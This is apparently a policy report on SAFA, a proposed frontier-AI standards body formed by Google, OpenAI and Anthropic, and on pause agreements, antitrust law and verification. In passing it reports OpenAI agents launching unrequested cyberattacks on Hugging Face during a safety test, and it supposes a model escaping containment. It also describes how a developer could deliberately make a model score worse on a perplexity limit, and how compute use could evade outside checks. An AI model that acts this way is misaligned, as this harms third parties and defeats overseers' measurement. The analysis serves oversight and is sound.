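The three companies had first hoped for a government partner. In early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still arguing that industry practices could prevent a race to the bottom if they developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

### How the government dropped out

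In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards. One of his reasons was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. During a safety test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The next day, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussing a standards body before the essay appeared.

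Other technology companies were already resisting. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cites CNN sources who said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea.

The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan reports that it didn't win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, instead attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from two prominent critics would have made it easier for officials who already disliked the order to block it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves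 before the government did anything more.

### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. JRJ's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed the work with Anthropic.

Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. They are the source for the name SAFA, the goal of launching by early 2027, the decision to go ahead without government oversight, and the list of functions. Many other outlets repeated the story, but that isn't independent confirmation.

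As of early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or any members besides themselves. According to Li Jia, the working group's candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. JRJ reports that the companies had contacted Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan helped shape Trump's AI action plan and left the White House in June to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*).

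Two of the possible scientific advisers know the subject very well but could have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so SAFA might have to decide whether its own adviser's organization qualified as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the government's testing office.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA's four main functions would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' past pledges into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

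SAFA's work on pledges may be its most useful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds. A company might promise, for example, to keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low. SAFA could replace this with a rule that no member may release a model if testers get dangerous instructions from it in more than two of 200 attempts. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could tell whether a company had kept to it.

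Incident reports could help companies learn from each other. California already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. SAFA could extend reporting to near misses and share the technical details among developers. If a model escaped containment at OpenAI, Google could then test its own models for the same failure the following month.

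The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to supplement its work. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier, although the standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*.

### Shared exposure

The Hugging Face incident suggests that at least some AI failures hurt the whole industry. The failure was OpenAI's, but Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. A company that took this advice would have good reason to want its rivals to keep their agents under control.

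But a business worried about OpenAI's agents could buy Anthropic's, and the two companies were competing for customers as Anthropic prepared to go public. SAFA's members therefore share the risk from incidents that could bring restrictions on everyone, but share much less of the risk from a failure that only sends customers to another member.

### Coverage

SAFA covers a small share of AI companies, but its three founders compete largely with each other for customers who want the best model available. A rule that binds all three would therefore remove much of the pressure to release early.

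How long the rule could delay a release would depend on how far the closest company outside SAFA is behind the founders. If that company is four months behind, a two-week test would take away little of the founders' lead. If SAFA held back the founders' models for six months, the outsider could overtake them. So SAFA may be able to sustain short delays for testing even if it can't sustain long ones.

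Meta is an important outsider. Li Jia reports that SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Under voluntary standards, Meta could refuse the test even if SAFA announced that a Meta model had crossed the capability threshold. Zuckerberg's opposition makes refusal more likely, though he might change his mind if large customers asked for the results.

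xAI is harder to predict. Elon Musk, who controls it through SpaceX, publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. But supporting a slowdown in general costs much less than letting an outsider test an unreleased model. xAI has also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, which demands less than SAFA might.

Meta and SpaceX did sign September's White House accord, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An agreement that doesn't require anyone to hold back a model can easily attract wider support than a strict testing standard.

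The accord might still give SAFA some influence over Meta and SpaceX, because both have promised to hire outside auditors. If SAFA's list of qualified auditors became the accepted one, both companies would have a reason to choose from it even if they never joined. However, their December deadline for hiring auditors will probably pass before SAFA has a list.

Open-weight developers could put a model through SAFA's tests before publishing it, which would be especially valuable because they can't recall the model afterward. They would find the rules on incident reports harder to follow, since they can't see most of what people do with a downloaded model. SAFA could write easier rules for them, but members would then complain that open-weight competitors had an unfair advantage.

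Chinese developers are even less likely to join. They would have little reason to show an unreleased model to a body that three American competitors created. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, and governments would handle cooperation with China. Keeping untested foreign models out of American businesses by legal means would require a government, as explained in the previous section.

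Companies outside SAFA can also weaken its rules. When SAFA set a threshold, each founder could ask for the kind of exception that OpenAI's framework already makes when a competitor has weaker safeguards. A member who wanted an easier test could cite Meta or Moonshot as the reason, without admitting that it wanted one.

### Costly exit

The founders haven't published membership terms, so nothing yet suggests that a company that left SAFA would face much more than bad publicity. It might even still be able to claim to follow an industry standard. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that another industry group had already proposed its own guidelines in August. The two groups may cover different subjects, but a hospital administrator probably wouldn't know the difference between SAFA and SAFE.

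Customers and insurers could make leaving more expensive. If large banks bought only from SAFA members, or insurers charged other developers more, a company would have more reason to stay. But AI developers don't have an insurance requirement like the one that helps keep nuclear operators in INPO.

### Timely detection

SAFA has more promise here than on most of the other conditions. Testing before release could find a dangerous ability before a company earned anything from it, and shared rules for reporting incidents could show when one company had more failures than the rest.

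Pre-launch testing and incident reporting both depend on what companies disclose. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and a test just before launch would come too late to catch misuse or an escape during that period. A company might also decide that an embarrassing failure didn't meet the definition of an incident.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could partly solve this problem. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give an outside team access similar to an employee's, so that the team could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. If SAFA required this of every member, it could learn about a breach much earlier. It would also need rules to keep one member's secrets from reaching another, which might be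 a good reason for the evaluators to report to SAFA's staff rather than its board.

### No announced penalties

The founders have not set out any enforcement powers for SAFA. This omission matters more than it would for a research group, because the main reason for SAFA is that voluntary promises have been too easy to break.

In July the leaders of the three companies seemed to want more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported bodies that could limit access to models they considered too dangerous. But they were discussing government-backed bodies, and a private group has much less power to limit access. Competitors who jointly keep a product off the market may also break antitrust law.

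A private body can still fine members who agree to it in advance, as sports leagues do under contracts with their teams. Each SAFA member could deposit $500 million in an account controlled by an independent panel, which could take the money if the member released a model that had failed a required test. A deposit would work better than a bill sent afterward because the panel wouldn't have to collect from an uncooperative company.

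Without the power to fine, SAFA could still publish its findings, suspend a member or withdraw its approval of a model. Publication could hurt a company that sells to cautious businesses, but it would do much less harm to one whose customers mainly want the cheapest or most capable model. Suspension would do little to deter a company that already wants to escape the rules.

Clear standards could also make public law more effective. If Google copied a SAFA threshold into the framework that California requires it to follow and then ignored the threshold, the state would have a much easier case than if Google had only promised to act responsibly. The maximum penalty would still be small compared with the income from a major model.

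### A weak backstop

The White House told the companies to agree among themselves first, which gives them some reason to produce a credible plan. But it's a weak threat from an administration that had just let its own order stall. Trump had also dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the message to companies at the September signing as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

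Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules. In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The government could still improvise, as it did twice over the summer, but the threat of government action is less useful when companies can't predict what would trigger it.

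California may do more. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's choices in implementing its frontier AI law will matter across the country and abroad. Governor Newsom has also appointed experts to advise on placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for their models, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Both measures were still proposals in September. If California adopted them, the companies would have a stronger reason to make SAFA work, because the state might be willing to rely on a respected private body.

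### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose SAFA has started work and adopted the limit of two dangerous answers in 200 attempts. A member plans to launch a model in two weeks. Its outside tester gets dangerous answers in 30 of 200 attempts. A company outside SAFA is about to release a competing model.

SAFA first has to find out about a failed test. If the member hired the tester, the result might go only to the member, and the failure might not count as an incident. SAFA would need a rule requiring testers to report every failure to it immediately.

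The member then objects that the test was unrealistic. SAFA could have a second qualified auditor repeat it within a few days, much faster than a court or an agency could decide. The second auditor finds 28 dangerous answers. The member adds a filter that reduces the number to nine, which is still too many.

SAFA asks the outsider to take the same test, but the outsider refuses. SAFA can't delay the outsider's launch unless the government helps. It can tell customers that nobody has tested the outsider's model to SAFA's standard, though this might sound like an advertisement for its members.

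The member must now decide whether to wait six weeks for a proper repair. It expects to earn $50 million a week from the model, so waiting would cost $300 million if its customers waited too. But if the outsider launches and a quarter of those customers sign one-year contracts with it, the member loses another $12.5 million a week for the remaining 46 weeks, bringing the total cost to $875 million.

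If the member launches anyway, it expects to lose $200 million of business from customers who care about SAFA's approval. With no other penalty, launching is better for the member whether or not the outsider launches. Now suppose the member has deposited $500 million and expects an 80% chance that the panel would take the deposit if it launched. The expected cost of launching rises to $600 million. The member would then wait if the outsider waited, but would still launch if the outsider did. An expected fine large enough to deter launches when only members compete can therefore be too small once a non-member enters the market.

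SAFA could raise the deposit, but a member might refuse to pay it or resign when the test results came back. SAFA would therefore have to hold each deposit for some time after a resignation. Reducing the cost of waiting might work better. If the member could safely launch a version that refused all advanced biology questions and kept 60% of the sales it would otherwise lose, delaying the full version would cost it $350 million, and it would comply even if the outsider launched.

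Once the competing model is on sale, SAFA could buy access and test it without the developer's permission. If the model passed, the member would have no excuse for releasing a more dangerous one. If it failed badly, SAFA could warn the public and give the results to CAISI. SAFA would still have to hold its member to the standard, but delaying the member's model would do less to protect the public, because someone who wanted dangerous instructions could get them from the competitor's.

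### The case for starting without a law

Supporters can reasonably argue that a limited body in 2027 is better than a perfect regulator that Congress never creates. According to an article in City Journal, an American policy magazine, self-regulation is the best prospect for sensible measures when neither party has persuaded voters that it has a better plan for AI.

A private body can also give lawmakers a starting point. Japan's crypto exchanges, for example, formed an association that the national regulator later recognized. SAFA could find out which tests produce consistent results and which incident reports are useful before a law made them compulsory. In November Amodei, one of the founders, proposed that Congress pass legislation requiring measures including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, much of which SAFA might try first.

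Common tests would help even if nobody enforced the results. When Google and OpenAI use different tests, a customer can't easily tell which model is safer. If they used the same test, a company that scored badly would have to explain its score to customers and its own employees.

Amodei thinks employees are especially important. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and talented engineers may be less able to change a policy that would cost their employer $875 million. But a standard could plausibly spread this way to companies that haven't joined SAFA.

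When Japan's association began, the country already had a licensing law and a regulator that could punish exchanges. Starting SAFA before Congress passes the law that would make it effective could delay that law, if American companies used SAFA to argue that Congress no longer needed to act.

### The critics

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for public rules in the Brookings article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. He is concerned with whether AI companies will make decisions in the public's interest. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, an earlier Brookings article he wrote with Blair Levin, calls for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that apply uniformly. It describes voluntary efforts like the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican signed, as commendable but not enough.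 SAFA as planned would fall short of that proposal, since it has no announced penalties and its standards would apply only to companies that accepted them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to who would be in charge. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and wants to help write its rules. A leading company might like rules that slow everyone equally, because they would preserve its lead. But a rule that holds back finished models could hurt the leader most, so we need to see SAFA's actual rules before we can tell whether they restrain the founders or protect them.

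Other critics fear that SAFA will become a barrier to new companies, especially open-source developers with little say in its standards. The standards are voluntary, but if customers such as banks and government agencies start requiring SAFA's approval, a small developer may have to pay for expensive tests that its competitors designed. The same requirements would give members a reason to obey SAFA, so its founders can't make approval commercially important without also burdening newcomers.

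They could reduce the problem by publishing the tests, letting non-members use them at cost, and having people with no stake in the founders decide which models count as frontier.

According to Li Jia, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made the more basic criticism that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organization, whether or not it can solve the problem. SAFA's founders could answer this without waiting for Congress by signing a contract that lets an independent panel stop any of the three from releasing a model that fails an agreed test. They would need to resolve the antitrust risk first.

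## Agreements between AI companies to slow down

Agreeing to slow down requires much more of a company than letting an independent panel hold back one finished model that failed a test. A company that trains its next model later may lose its place among the leaders as well as a few weeks of sales. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits that would slow the whole industry.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

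Anthropic made its offer in an essay about recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors). It expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead, Lawfare, June 2026). The company argued that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead.

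This differs from the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. In the repeated game example, a company earned 10 if everyone held back, 6 if nobody did, and 2 if it held back alone. A company that promises to stop alone risks ending up with 2, while one that promises to stop only if the others do gets 10 if they agree and 6 if they don't. The second company gives up nothing until another accepts, so Anthropic's statement is weak evidence of how much it would give up. The statement could still be useful, because companies that would all prefer a joint slowdown need a way to find out that they agree.

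The conditional promise also depends on verification. Suppose a company stops because it believes its rival has stopped, and that belief has probability v of being true. The company's expected payoff is 10v + 2(1 − v), which is better than 6 only if v is above one-half. If outsiders can't check what the rival is doing, a company with ordinary suspicions may refuse a deal that both sides want.

According to Anthropic, a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Felstead notes that no company paused when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked them to in 2023, and blames the companies' lack of confidence in each other. The companies may also have disagreed with the request.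 Amodei wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling more powerful ones.

### Anthropic's delay

By September 2026 Amodei had come to favor slowing AI development, though he still did not favor stopping it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its next generation. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became that powerful would greatly reduce the risk. But he left limits on the speed of progress to an industry-wide agreement, parts of which would need government support.

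In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His opposition to a pause is hard to reconcile with the company's June statement, although a short pause that included developers in several countries would avoid part of his objection.

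Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. The main reasons, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

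The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps would achieve in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its forecasting model predicts that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The main assumption is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever the company has learned by then, so the resulting AI may be nearly as advanced as if training had started on time. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

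The waiting periods do better because they slow the research itself. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research, the model predicts that AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

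All of these are medians of very wide ranges, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be impressed by six weeks. But its basic argument, that a company can delay a product by six weeks while delaying its own progress by much less, doesn't depend on the exact figures. Investors gave no sign that they expected the delay to be expensive. Shares in Anthropic, by then a public company, rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is poor evidence, though, since the essay contained other news.

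### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Later on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of restraint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), a developer would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

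They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier. Competitors therefore had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it had stopped and for how long.

A limit needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one-half, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is always one-quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means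 better prediction.

On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, developers might agree, for example, not to go below 0.74 until they could monitor a model's behavior to an agreed standard.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,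 adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable, and Kaplan warned that heavier use of reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path".

The figures also aren't comparable between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so 0.76 at one company might correspond to 0.80 at the other. An outside body could solve this by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it.

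It would then have to watch for an unusual form of cheating, in which a company near a limit makes its model look worse on a test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. A developer could presumably leave such a weakness in its model on purpose, raising the perplexity with little harm to the product.

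AI models could keep improving even under a perfectly enforced limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a one-year freeze on perplexity would still allow about six months of ordinary progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

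Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though weaker than other plans for slowing down, and they would combine it with other measures. This seems right. Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses, so he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how useful a limit on a single number would be.

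### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show that there was an agreement. If Anthropic decides on its own to delay a model, it hasn't broken section 1, even though its customers get the model later.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", or automatically, whatever the reasons for them. They usually treat an agreement to limit output the same way, because it can also keep prices high. Suppose three AI companies agree that none of them will release a better model before July. A customer who would have had a better model in April has to go on paying for the old one, and no company has to cut its price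 to keep that customer.

Courts make exceptions when an industry can't exist without some cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to restrictions on televised college football because teams have to agree on rules before they can play each other. It still ruled against the restrictions. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on when to release them, so the comparison helps them only a little.

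Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that prohibited its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and for damages equal to three times the harm. Friendly federal officials couldn't prevent this, because state attorneys general and private customers can also sue. Courts have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors, as the Nasdaq dealers' pricing convention shows.

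#### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work too. They all resume once they have adequate protections in place.

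Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure alone, there is little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court could easily see it as a plain agreement to limit output. In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. In the fourth version, a law requires the pause, which removes the antitrust problem.

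The legally safest form of voluntary pause is also the one that Anthropic thinks would achieve little. A written commitment, a duty to notify the other companies, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the companies had an agreement.

#### The first lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need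 a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as proof that the companies knew the risk. Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver, which they present as proof of intent.

The case is weakest on the alleged agreement. The companies had confirmed work on a standards body, but a plan to write common tests isn't an agreement to delay releasing models. The case could still discourage cooperation, because a company that speaks openly about slowing down now knows that its words may be quoted in a complaint.

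### Standards bodies and government approval

Standards bodies have more freedom under antitrust law. Competitors have long met to agree on standards for screw sizes and electrical safety, and US law applies the rule of reason to an organization that develops standards through an open and balanced process. This protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court ruled that their conduct was not immune from antitrust law.

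SAFA could therefore write a test, publish it and report the results at fairly low risk. The risk would be higher if its members promised each other not to sell any model that fails, and higher still if they agreed not to train larger models before a set date, since that rule would apply to safe and dangerous models alike.

Government approval protects an agreement from antitrust law only if the approval has a legal basis. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court found that antitrust law did not apply to brokers' fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC had used it. The commissions were plain price-fixing, so government approval doesn't show that an agreement serves the public. Informal encouragement gives much less protection. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Court said that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of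 a scheme could not make it legal. The White House's request that AI companies agree on standards would probably not protect them either.

The Defense Production Act could in principle give companies that agree to slow down a defense against antitrust suits. Thomas suggested using it for a voluntary AI body, as described earlier. The president, or an official acting for the president, first has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. Companies can then draft a voluntary agreement with the government, under rules about notice and who attends the meetings. The attorney general has to conclude that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved terms can then use the antitrust defense. In 2020 the government used this procedure to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

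That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas a slowdown would hold products back. The president would have to argue that slower AI development strengthens national defense, which this administration seems unlikely to do.

### Felstead's proposals

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes several narrower changes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions when companies can link them to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a public process with a time limit. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law, so that developers could warn each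 other about dangerous models.

Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into doing so. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Guidelines and reviews can reassure companies about federal enforcement, but customers could still sue.

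These proposals suit a pause triggered by a failed test much better than they suit a general slowdown. A court or an agency could check whether a model had shown a dangerous capability and whether the pause ended once the developers fixed the problem. It would have more trouble judging whether the whole industry was improving its models too quickly.

### Is antitrust law an excuse?

In October, Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that it suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

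The companies' conduct partly supports the critics. Anthropic delayed pretraining and OpenAI paused training, both without an antitrust exemption. Embedded evaluators, published risk reports and longer internal testing don't require an agreement with competitors, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for not adopting them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also began planning SAFA without waiting for Congress.

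The fear is much more reasonable for a binding promise to hold back models. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies either, partly because the industry is already concentrated. If the companies were mainly worried about safety, a narrow exemption with public terms, an outside auditor and an expiry date should be enough. Broad immunity is harder to justify because it would also cover agreements that only protected the leading companies.

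### What outsiders would have to verify

A slowdown could restrict at least three things: how much computing a company uses for research, which models it trains, and how it uses new models internally. Outsiders can easily see a public release, but they can't see any of these.

Satellite images and electricity records can show roughly how large a data center is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Suppose a company has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which Thomas would make membership of a regulator compulsory, would occupy 50,000 of those chips, or 5%, for about 58 days. An observer outside the building would probably miss it.

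Somebody with access to a company's internal systems would have a much better chance than an outsider of verifying that the company has slowed down, because those systems record which jobs run on which chips. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about speed verifiable and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Evaluators could confirm fairly easily that a particular pretraining run had not started. Reinforcement learning would be harder to monitor because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which can look like ordinary use, and because a company can divide the work among many smaller jobs. Evaluators would also need to know about any computing the company rents elsewhere.

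Anthropic's 14-day wait would also be hard to verify. Evaluators would have to check which model wrote a piece of code or designed an experiment, and when the 14 days began. A company that improved its model a little every week could claim that no version was new enough to require a wait. Lifland's estimates assume that every small improvement starts its own waiting period, and a looser definition would shorten the delay.

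Verification can also reveal sensitive information to competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer idea of where it stood. Evaluators could reduce such disclosure by reporting only whether a company had crossed a limit. That might also lower the antitrust risk, since competitors would exchange less of this information.

As of early December 2026, evaluators embedded at Anthropic could in principle check the company's delay. An agreement would need the same access at every leading developer, including any in China close enough to overtake the others. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but he expects verification to be difficult. No American company can send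 evaluators into a Chinese one without both governments' help.
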